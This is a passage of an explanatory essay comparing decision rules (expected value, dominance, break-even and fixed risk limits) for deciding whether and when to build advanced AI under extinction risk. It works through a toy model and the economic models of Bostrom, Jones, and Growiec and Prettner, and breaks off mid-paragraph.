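# Decision rules for catastrophic AI risk: maxipok, precaution and expected value

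## The choice, the uncertainty and a worked example

A decision rule is a procedure for working out what someone should do from what they believe and value. Given a list of options, the possible results of each, and some account of how good and how likely those results are, it picks an option or at least rules some out. The best-known rule is to maximize expected value: for each option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products, then take the option with the highest total. Other rules give bad outcomes extra weight, compare options only by their worst outcomes, or forbid any option whose risk exceeds a set level.

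In most everyday choices, these rules lead to the same decision. They lead to different decisions when an option offers a great benefit but also a real chance of irreversible disaster. Many people who build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, think it is such an option. The disaster they have in mind is an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Two people can agree on how likely that is and how bad it would be, and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they follow different decision rules.

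### Similar fears, opposite choices

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees then publicly backed him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He was worried about future systems and called the risk from present models low, according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill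 all humans'*.

Hubinger did not resign. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, read Hubinger and Coxon as disagreeing over the argument that a company which stops merely hands the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger found it a good enough reason to keep working, and Coxon did not.

Joe Benton is a closer comparison because Hubinger used to manage him. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent organization that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) vouched that Hubinger's figure was sincere, gave none of his own, and wrote that just holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win. A month later Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, went further. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier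 AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" and called on staff to quit.

Paul Christiano, who had run alignment research at OpenAI years before, moved the other way. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term and, in the same announcement, said he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce that risk.

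These people do not necessarily follow different decision rules, because a researcher's choice of employer is different from humanity's choice to build or not to build. Someone who expects rivals to carry on regardless may prefer that a careful person work at the leading company, even while wishing the whole race would stop. Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic employee who backed Coxon, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon's disagreement seems to have been partly about the facts of the race. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners sooner or later, and that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes struck him as excessive (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

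So the public record mixes at least beliefs about the danger, beliefs about what other people will do, and ways of choosing under risk. We can find out how much the ways of choosing matter only by holding everything else constant, which requires an artificial case and a few defined terms.

### The parts of a decision

Decision theory, a branch of economics, statistics and philosophy, studies choice when the results are uncertain. It describes a choice in terms of acts (the options open to the decision maker) and states (the ways the world might be, as far as the decision maker knows). An act combined with a state yields an outcome.

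Take a patient with a growth that is either harmless or dangerous. Those are the two states. She can leave it alone or have it removed, and those are the acts. If she leaves it, she will live another 20 years if it is harmless and another 10 if it is dangerous. The operation is hard on the body and gives her 18 years in either state. With a 10% probability that the growth is dangerous, leaving it has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 years, against 18 for the operation. In general, for an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

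$$\text{EV}(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, v(o)$$

where *P(o | a)* is the probability of the outcome if she chooses that act and *v(o)* is the outcome's value.

Years of life are only a proxy for value. A patient with small children may care much more about the next ten years than about the ten after that. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is according to the decision maker, and this patient might assign 100 to twenty years, 97 to eighteen and 80 to ten. At a 10% risk, leaving the growth alone still has the higher expected value, 98 against 97, but the margin is now smaller relative to what she stands to lose. The ranking doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, leaves the options in the same order of expected value.

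Sometimes a person can choose between two options without knowing any probabilities. Suppose a gentler operation becomes available that gives the patient 19 years whether the growth is harmless or dangerous. It is better than the old operation in both states, so she can rule out the old one without knowing the odds. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

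The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe choice under uncertainty as a two-step procedure. The decision maker first discards dominated acts, a step on which researchers essentially agree, and then chooses among the rest. Leaving the growth is best if it is harmless and the operation is best if it is dangerous, so no act is best in both cases. For the second step, they write, "There is no singularly optimal way to proceed", only ways that are more or less reasonable. One is to maximize expected value, which requires a probability for every state. Other criteria use no probabilities and favor an act with tolerable results in every state. Dominitz and Manski decline to call any of these criteria more intelligent than the others, and they add that decision theory does not determine what people should want.

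They do insist on care over which states to include. Changing the list of states can change the choice markedly, even if the options, values and rule stay the same. For example, if the doctor forgets that the growth might be dangerous, leaving it alone appears to dominate both operations.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

A casino knows the odds at roulette from the wheel's design, and a life insurer knows its odds nearly as well from decades of death records. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, because no known civilization has built one.

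Economists call the insurer's situation risk. They call the other situation Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), ambiguity or deep uncertainty. Dominitz and Manski treat these three terms as synonyms for a situation in which a person can list the possible states but puts no probability distribution on them. A slightly wider definition suits the debate about AI. Uncertainty is deep when nobody can defend a single probability for an important outcome, whether or not they can defend a range.

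Estimates of the danger from AI fit that description. They differ enormously. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning, considers it much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports both views, along with estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, found a typical answer of 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These figures do not all describe the same event, because some people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilization.

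The spread of estimates alone would not prove much, since people also disagree about questions that have good answers. The estimators' opinions of their own numbers are more informative. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated 10% to 20%, but he has also said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Suppose two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at "about 10%". The first means a known chance, like that of rolling a particular number on a ten-sided die. The second means that anything from 1% to 30% seems defensible, but she would say 10% if pressed. Someone who maximizes expected value need not treat the two estimates differently. If the true chance seems equally likely to be 1% or 19%, for example, the average is 10%, and only the average enters the calculation. Several other rules do treat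 the estimates differently, because those rules use the range itself or its most pessimistic end. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears a measured failure rate.

The width of the range therefore matters, and a range can be too narrow or too wide. Dominitz and Manski use the phrase "incredible certitude" for strong belief without a credible foundation, and announcing that the risk from AI is 10.0% would be an example. They use the word "nihilist" for someone who disregards the credible information there is. Allowing anything from 0% to 100%, after years of experiments on how AI systems behave, would come close to that.

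In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh concedes that expected value is harder to apply under deep uncertainty, when nobody can specify the probabilities as an actuary would. But he thinks it would be a mistake to stop weighing costs and benefits, because we would lose a disciplined way of reckoning with how much extinction would destroy. That is a reason to keep calculating expected value, but the decision rules differ on whether the calculation should settle the matter.

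### Two senses of "tolerable risk"

Tolerable risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a given rule still permits an option. The term refers to two quite different things, and people arguing about AI often switch between them.

One is a break-even point. In the patient's case, let *q* be the probability that her growth is dangerous. Leaving it alone is worth 20 − 10*q* years on average. The old operation is worth 18 years, so she breaks even at *q* = 20% and should have surgery only if the risk is higher. If she can have the gentler operation, worth 19 years, the break-even risk falls to 10%. The growth, her values and her rule are the same, but she has a better alternative. A break-even risk is always relative to an alternative, so anyone who quotes one needs to name the alternative too.

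The other sense is a fixed limit. A risk limit, in this sense, is a probability of harm that an activity may not exceed, whatever its benefits. For example, a hospital might have a policy of treating every patient whose chance of a dangerous growth is above 5%. The figure stays at 5% whether surgery improves or gets worse. It may have come from a calculation long ago, but staff don't redo that calculation for each patient.

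Both kinds of reasoning appear in the disputes of 2026. The argument that less careful companies will build superintelligence anyway relies on a break-even point, because the worse the alternative is, the more risk a careful company can justify. The comparison with ordinary engineering relies on a fixed limit, which does not depend on how dangerous the alternatives are. Axios points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing such odds for the next generation of aircraft. Bengio's sentence, read literally, sets the fixed limit at zero.

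Two people who disagree about whether a 10% risk is tolerable may therefore be answering different questions. Someone could accept both answers, agreeing that taking a 10% risk is better than the available alternatives but still holding that no company may impose that risk on everybody else.

### The worked example

Suppose humanity as a whole can choose between building advanced AI now, building it after a ten-year delay, and never building it. The numbers that follow are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not forecasts.

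Building now carries a probability *p* of catastrophe. Delay gives researchers time to make the technology safer, which halves the risk to *p*/2, but humanity faces a 1% background risk during the wait. Background risk is the chance of catastrophe from causes other than the AI system being decided on, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Never building AI removes *p* but exposes humanity to background risk for much longer, at 5% over the whole period. The best guess for *p* is 10%, and the defensible range is 1% to 30%.

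| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of survival if *p* = 1% | Chance of survival if *p* = 10% | Chance of survival if *p* = 30% | Value if humanity survives | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | *p* | 99% | 90% | 70% | 100 | 0 |
| Build after ten years | 1%, then *p*/2 | 98.51% | 94.05% | 84.15% | 95 | 0 |
| Never build | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 60 | 0 |

The figures for delay come from multiplying two chances of survival, 0.99 × (1 − *p*/2). If 10,000 worlds chose to wait, 100 would perish during the ten years. The other 9,900 would build AI, and if *p* is 10%, 5% of those, or 495, would then perish, leaving 9,405.

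The values express how good each outcome is, from extinction at 0 to safe advanced AI now at 100. Putting extinction at 0 follows a convention in economics. Leigh's lecture multiplies human welfare at each moment by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 for ever after extinction, and adds up the results over time. Extinction therefore means losing all the welfare that would have followed. The 0 also stands in for existential catastrophes that people live through, which is crude but keeps the table shorter. Survival without AI gets 60 because it is a good future but well short of the best one. The five points between 100 and 95 represent what is lost by waiting ten years, for instance the lives of people who die in that time of diseases that advanced AI would have cured.

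The values here must have a meaning that doesn't depend on any decision rule. A value of 60 means that survival without AI lies three-fifths of the way from extinction to the best outcome. Economists often measure utility by asking which gambles a person would accept, but that method assumes the person maximizes expected utility. These values aren't measured that way, so the 60 doesn't imply that anyone would swap survival without AI for a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of extinction.

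Dominance eliminates none of the three options in the table, because each is best in some state. If AI built today would be safe, building now gives 100 and beats both of the others. If today's AI would be fatal but ten more years of research would fix it, delaying is best, provided no other catastrophe comes first. If AI would be fatal whenever people built it, never building is the only option with any prospect of survival. The choice must therefore be made at the second of Dominitz and Manski's two steps.

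The example leaves out a lot, and some of its simplifications favour particular options. It assumes that safe AI ends background risk, or that the values of 100 and 95 already allow for whatever risk remains, which favours building. It also assumes that ten years of delay would halve the danger, which favours waiting. It has one chooser and no race, so it excludes the argument that stopping merely hands the lead to a less careful rival, on which Stanciuc saw Hubinger and Coxon disagree. It treats the background risks of 1% and 5% as known, which in reality they are not, so all the deep uncertainty is in *p*. Because *p* affects only the two options that involve building AI, the survival chance for never building stays at 95% across its row.

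Economists have made much more elaborate models of the same dilemma. Leigh describes one, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in which the possible futures range from explosive growth to extinction. In some versions, the typical person would rather not develop the technology at all. Leigh compares such a technology to a bridge that halves everyone's travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it. A richer model is better for working out what to do about AI, but a simpler one is useful for comparing decision rules because readers can see every number in it.

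The four values, the background risks, the best guess for *p* and its range are the same under every rule. So if one rule recommends building now and another forbids it, the difference must come from the rules themselves rather than from different forecasts or values.

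## Expected value when the choice is to build or never build

Without the ten-year delay, the worked example has two options left, to build advanced AI now or never build it. Few people want to give up the technology forever, but some expect a pause to have that result. The pseudonymous blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress currently depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause now would probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and research. For anyone who agrees, the two-option choice is close to the real one. It is also the simplest case for seeing how much risk is acceptable under expected value. Published answers for the maximum acceptable risk range from about 0.001% to 97%, and nearly all of that spread comes from differences in how people value the outcomes.

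### The break-even risk in the worked example

At a risk *p* from AI, building now has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*). Never building has one of 0.95 × 60 = 57, whatever *p* is. The two options tie when

$$100(1-p) = 57, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.43.$$

Someone who maximizes expected value therefore prefers building to never building whenever *p* is below 43%. Never building has an expected value of 57. Building has an expected value of 90 at the best guess of 10%, and 70 at 30%, the top of the defensible range. Deep uncertainty about *p* doesn't change the choice here, because building has the higher expected value throughout that range.

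Some informed people hold estimates above the break-even point. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. With that figure for *p*, building is worth only 50, and never building wins. (His estimate presumably allows for some chance that nobody builds such AI. If so, his figure for the danger once people do build it must be somewhat higher.)

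The same reasoning works for any pair of values:

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{\text{expected value of never building}}{\text{value of building successfully}}$$

Here *p*\* is the break-even risk. The right-hand side contains a ratio between the values of two futures, and small changes of opinion about that ratio can reverse the choice. The forecast of the danger from AI is not part of this calculation and matters only when someone compares it with *p*\*. If survival without AI were valued at 95 instead of 60, never building would be worth 90.25 and the break-even risk would drop to 9.75%, just under the best guess. Background risk matters less. Removing it lowers the break-even risk from 43% to 40%, and quadrupling it to 20% raises the break-even risk to 52%.

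The formula also assumes that a failed AI project is worth 0. Some people fear outcomes worse than extinction, such as permanent servitude. If failure were worth −100, as far below extinction as the best outcome is above it, the break-even risk would halve to 21.5%.

Replacing the example's 60 with a realistic number requires estimating how good life with advanced AI would be compared with life without it. One way is to count years of life, and another is to put a price on them.

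### Counting years of life

In his earlier work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only what would be best for people alive today. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, whereas an impersonal view also counts the value of possible future lives.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The patient might die during the operation. Without it, he can expect to live only months, as a small daily risk of death adds up. If it succeeds, he gains many years in better health. Bostrom thinks humanity is in the patient's position because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, so never building superintelligence is not a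 safe choice for them.

His simplest model, which he calls go/no-go, needs two numbers. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. For life after a successful launch, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would still die in accidents, for instance, but they would live for about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If the launch kills everyone at once with probability *x*, then it raises life expectancy when

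$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

The break-even risk is high mainly because the assumed lifespan after a successful launch is so long. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, which is still high for an ordinary technology. A successful launch would need to raise life expectancy from 40 years to only about 44.4 to justify a 10% chance that everyone dies.

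Bostrom also gives a general version that allows for the quality of life:

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}$$

*m*₀ is the annual death rate without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch. If the death rate stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so 40 years corresponds to an *m*₀ of 2.5% and 1,400 years to an *m*₁ of about 0.07%. *q*₀ and *q*₁ are weights for how good a year of life is in each case. A life without superintelligence is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and a life after a successful launch is worth *q*₁/*m*₁. The fraction in the formula is the first value divided by the second. If a successful launch made life twice as good without lengthening it, the break-even risk would be 50%. If it also added 20 years, the break-even risk would be 67%.

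These calculations treat the thousandth year of life as just as valuable as the next one, but most people don't seem to see it that way. Bostrom remarks that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He therefore adds diminishing returns in his later models, using a curve from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. On that curve, 1,400 years is about 14 times as good as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This lowers the break-even risk in the go/no-go model only slightly, from 97% to about 93%. Someone who followed the curve would refuse the coin flip, but would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining lifespan.

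Impatience matters much more. Bostrom's middle setting for the discount rate is 3% a year, so a year of life counts for about 3% less for every year one has to wait for it. Most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they then count for almost nothing. Forty years of expected life shrinks to the equivalent of 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 shrinks to 33, so the break-even risk is only 44%. Adding diminishing returns lowers it to 35%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, as in several of Bostrom's models, it rises to 61%. Most of his paper uses such settings to work out how long to wait, not whether to build at all, but they show that the 97% in the simplest model depends heavily on the lack of discounting.

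An average also leaves out differences between people. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. If everybody gained 20 years, a person with 10 years left would break even at a 67% risk and a person with 60 years left at 25%, but a single launch would expose both to the same risk.

### Growth against extinction

Counting life-years leaves out the benefit most economists would mention first, that advanced AI could make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, asks how much danger that wealth would justify. He imagines a planner who decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10%, about five times the historical growth rate in the United States, and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. To keep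 the mathematics simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and if humanity survives, people live at the new standard forever. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration.

The planner has to compare lives with money. Economists do this by looking at how much people will pay, or forgo in wages, to avoid small risks of death. On Jones's figures, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, and a typical person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. One more year of AI therefore costs 1% of something worth six years' consumption, which is 6% of a year's consumption. It brings a 10% gain. Both the loss and the gain apply to every future year and to every person, so the length of the future and the size of the population cancel out. The planner should carry on as long as

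$$\delta \, v(c) < g,$$

where *δ* is the yearly extinction risk, *g* is the growth rate and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes *c*.

With a yearly risk of 2%, the cost is 12% and the gain is still 10%, so the planner never starts. At 1% the planner starts, but people value their lives more highly as they get richer, so the planner stops once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, when the cost equals the gain.

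How soon that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If it is 1, known as logarithmic utility, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to her. If it is 2, the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much, and if it is 3, an eighth.

With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value of a year of life rises from six years' consumption to ten, which takes 40 years at Jones's growth rate. At a 1% risk each year, the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 33%, and the planner accepts it. With a coefficient of 2, the same increase needs only a 57% rise in consumption, so the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2%.

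These totals are not quite break-even risks. With logarithmic utility, the planner stops at 33% because one more year isn't worth the danger, even though the whole 40-year gamble still beats having no AI. Jones's second model does give break-even risks. In it, the planner either adopts AI or rejects it, all the danger comes at adoption, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. The results are similar, at 35% with a coefficient just above 1, 4.9% with a coefficient of 2 and 1.9% with a coefficient of 3.

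Jones calls the coefficient a measure of risk aversion, but his planner still maximizes expected value. The planner's caution comes entirely from the numbers assigned to the outcomes.

### Why unlimited wealth is worth so little

Even if the AI delivered infinite consumption on its first day, the break-even risk would rise only from 4.9% to 7.1% with a coefficient of 2, and from 1.9% to 2.6% with a coefficient of 3.

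This is because utility has a ceiling whenever the coefficient is above 1. With a coefficient of 2 and Jones's price of life, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Utility is therefore 6 today, 6.9 for someone ten times richer, and 7 for someone infinitely rich. People in a rich country already have six-sevenths of the maximum, and they would lose all of it in an extinction. If the alternative were today's standard of living for ever, a planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, in exchange for unlimited wealth. Ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which in Jones's model halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

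Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption has infinite utility, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses coefficients of relative risk aversion above 1.

We can apply his argument to the worked example. If AI could offer only wealth, and survival without AI were already worth six-sevenths of the best outcome, the 60 in the table should be about 86. The break-even risk would then fall from 43% to about 19%. Building would still have the higher expected value at the best guess of 10%, but not at the top of the range.

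The result also depends on how rich a person is. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half years' consumption. For her, even an AI with a 2% yearly extinction risk would be worth running for a while, although the average American would refuse to start it. Jones concludes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, and Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about people with little time left.

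Far more cautious figures come from a similar model, the one that Leigh describes in his lecture. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suppose that AI raises growth from 1.75% to as much as 40% a year, and compare the result with a world that never adopts it. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of about 45% under logarithmic utility. A coefficient of 1.5 lowers that to 0.28%, and a coefficient of 2 to about 0.001%. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table and their formula both give 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%.)

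A coefficient of 2 gives 0.001% here and 4.9% in Jones's model, even though Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth. The difference comes from the value they implicitly put on life. They set the utility of life to zero at a minimum level of subsistence, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is then worth about 11 years' consumption, not far from Jones's six. With a coefficient of 2, it is worth about 47,000 years' consumption, which is far more than anyone's behaviour suggests. Jones adjusts his utility function for each coefficient so that a year of life is always worth six years' consumption today. His figures of 2% to 5% are therefore a better guide to what diminishing returns imply than Growiec and Prettner's much smaller ones.

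### Why longer lives raise the tolerable risk again

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold would probably help to cure diseases too. Jones allows for this by halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy in his model from 100 to 200 years. His break-even risks then look like this:

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
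|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the rows for 2 and 3, halving the death rate matters far more than unlimited wealth. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". People can still gain more good years even though the ceiling on utility limits how good each year can be.

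A rough calculation shows where the 25% to 30% comes from. Jones's planner discounts each person's future by 2% a year, 1% for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying, so a steady stream of good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If the death rate falls by half, the discount rate drops to 1.5% and the same stream is worth about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about 50 years, so the planner would break even at a 25% risk even if nobody got richer. Extra consumption adds the last few percentage points.

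Jones and Bostrom disagree less than their figures suggest. Bostrom's high tolerance for risk comes from assuming very long lives, while Jones's low tolerance comes from considering wealth alone. On Jones's assumptions, someone who expects AI to bring great riches but little medical progress should accept a risk of only a few percent, while someone who expects it to double lifespans should accept more than a quarter. People who debate how much AI risk is tolerable are often disagreeing, without noticing it, about how much AI could do against ageing.

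### Everyone together, or most people separately

Life expectancy is an average, so very different events can produce the same figure. Suppose that anyone who survives a launch will live 1,400 years. One launch has a 97% chance of killing all eight billion people, while another is certain to kill a random 97% of them and leave 240 million alive. The go/no-go model ranks the two equally because each person's chance of survival is 3% either way. Bostrom accepts this in a footnote, saying that the probability of doom can stand more generally for the expected share of the population that dies.

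Almost everyone would call it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Critics argue that anyone who rejects those certain deaths should also reject the all-or-nothing gamble. The gamble looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about what comes afterwards, because it could drive humanity extinct, whereas 240 million survivors could have children and rebuild.

In reply to readers who raised the point, Bostrom says that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results were equally good or bad. He points out that the lottery gives everyone an equal chance but leaves them with wildly unequal lives, which some people think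 is bad in itself.

The last two replies show that the cases differ, but neither is a strong argument. Launching a system that will probably kill everyone is a decision, and it is hard to describe as merely letting progress continue. A person would also have to care a great deal about equality to prefer near-certain extinction to a world with 240 million survivors. The first reply is more convincing, although it implies that expected years of life cannot settle the matter alone.

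The same problem affects Jones's results, as he acknowledges. His planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. He writes that many people feel extinction is worse, and that building this feeling into the model could lower the break-even risks. Growiec and Prettner suggest a possible source of the feeling. A species can survive a good deal of individual risk-taking, because when some individuals die, others can have children and the population recovers, but nothing offsets a risk that strikes everybody at once. They cite work in evolutionary economics which found that natural selection should favour more caution about shared risks than about separate ones. This may explain why people feel that extinction is worse, but it doesn't prove that they are right.

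### Future generations and what people want

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper more broadly in *Full speed ahead!*. He is struck that the paper considers only people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many readers, including him, to take extinction seriously. If the calculation leaves out future generations, extinction is no worse than eight billion deaths.

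Jones shows that including future generations can either raise or lower the tolerable risk. He reduces his planner's discount rate so that people in the distant future count for more. If AI brings only unlimited consumption, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a coefficient of 2, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%, because the very large number of future people would also benefit from longer lives.

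Part of that jump comes from his assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. He therefore offers a simpler case, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives exactly 100 years. If AI let them live 200 years, twice as many people would be alive at any time. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange.

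The result depends on Jones's comparison between a world where every future generation has long lives and one where no generation ever does. If people without AI would find the same cures in a few centuries, building it would add only a few centuries of longer lives, while extinction would still eliminate the whole future. An impersonal planner would then accept much less risk. Counting future generations increases both the possible gains and the possible losses, but a strict choice between building and never building probably overstates the gains.

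Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He imagines asking an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that she would not accept even 1% and would find the question absurd. One could reply that such people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström regards that as a kind of paternalism he could not support. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

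Bostrom does discuss one kind of preference, concern for other people. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more time to wait. But her grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake, and Bostrom guesses that the two preferences roughly cancel out. As Häggström observes, this covers only concern for people who are already alive. It leaves out the preference of anyone who simply wants humanity to continue.

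Häggström offers no survey to support his guess about the ordinary person, and people's answers to such a strange question might not be stable. But Bostrom's coin-flip example supports the guess. Bostrom's curve for diminishing returns implies that people would accept a 40% chance of death to double their remaining years. If most people would refuse that as well, the curve understates their caution, and his break-even risks are too high even for people who care only about themselves.

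Bostrom's general answer to such complaints is that he limited his question on purpose. The paper's subtitle restricts it to "mundane considerations for existing people", and he leaves the impersonal view for later work. He says in his conclusion that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He has since added that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks that part is worth studying separately. Häggström calls the limits on scope "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this part first, when people who could act on it may be close to building superintelligence.

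The paper's abstract includes the claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The person-affecting assumption behind it is stated one sentence earlier and is easy to miss. Working out what one moral view implies without endorsing it is legitimate, but this claim goes further than Bostrom's later explanation that the simple model is only about life expectancy.

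## Expected value when waiting or spending lowers the risk

In the worked example, building AI now has a higher expected value than never building it if the risk is below 43%. When the ten-year delay is again an option, building now has the highest expected value only if the risk is below about 11%.

### Three options instead of two

Delay has an expected value of 0.99 × (1 − *p*/2) × 95, or 94.05 × (1 − *p*/2), and it ties with building now when

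$$100(1-p) = 94.05\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{5.95}{52.975} \approx 11.2\%.$$

Delay has the highest expected value from that probability up to 78.8%, above which never building does. At the best guess of 10%, building now and delay are worth nearly the same, 90 and 89.3. At 30%, delay is worth 79.9 and building now 70, so the choice now depends on where *p* lies in the defensible range.

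The 5.95 in the formula is the expected value, in points, that a ten-year delay would lose if AI were already perfectly safe. Five of those points come from the lateness itself and the rest from background risk. Whether the delay is worth that loss depends on how much of the danger it removes. If it removed a quarter instead of half, the break-even risk would rise to 20%, and if it removed a tenth, to 39%. If it removed none, building now would have the higher expected value at any risk below 100%.

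Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In Gan's model, each month of using a powerful AI system adds danger, and each step up to a stronger system adds further danger, however slowly a company takes that step. Slower development therefore increases the total danger unless researchers use the extra time to make the systems safer.

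Putting more computing power into safety research might lower the risk a lot. In Gan's main scenario, a company developing AI at full speed runs a 75% risk of catastrophe. If it first puts all its computing power into safety research and accepts a delay of up to a year, the risk falls to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. The 8% allows for research being less productive than Gan's central assumption, but that assumption comes from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data.

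### The best launch date

Bostrom also lets the launch date vary and asks which date gives people alive today the longest life expectancy. As in his go/no-go model, people die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before a successful launch and *m*₁ of 1/1400 a year after it. This model adds safety work that steadily lowers the risk of a fatal launch. If that work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls at a continuous rate *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Removing 10% a year, for example, gives an *r* of about 0.105.

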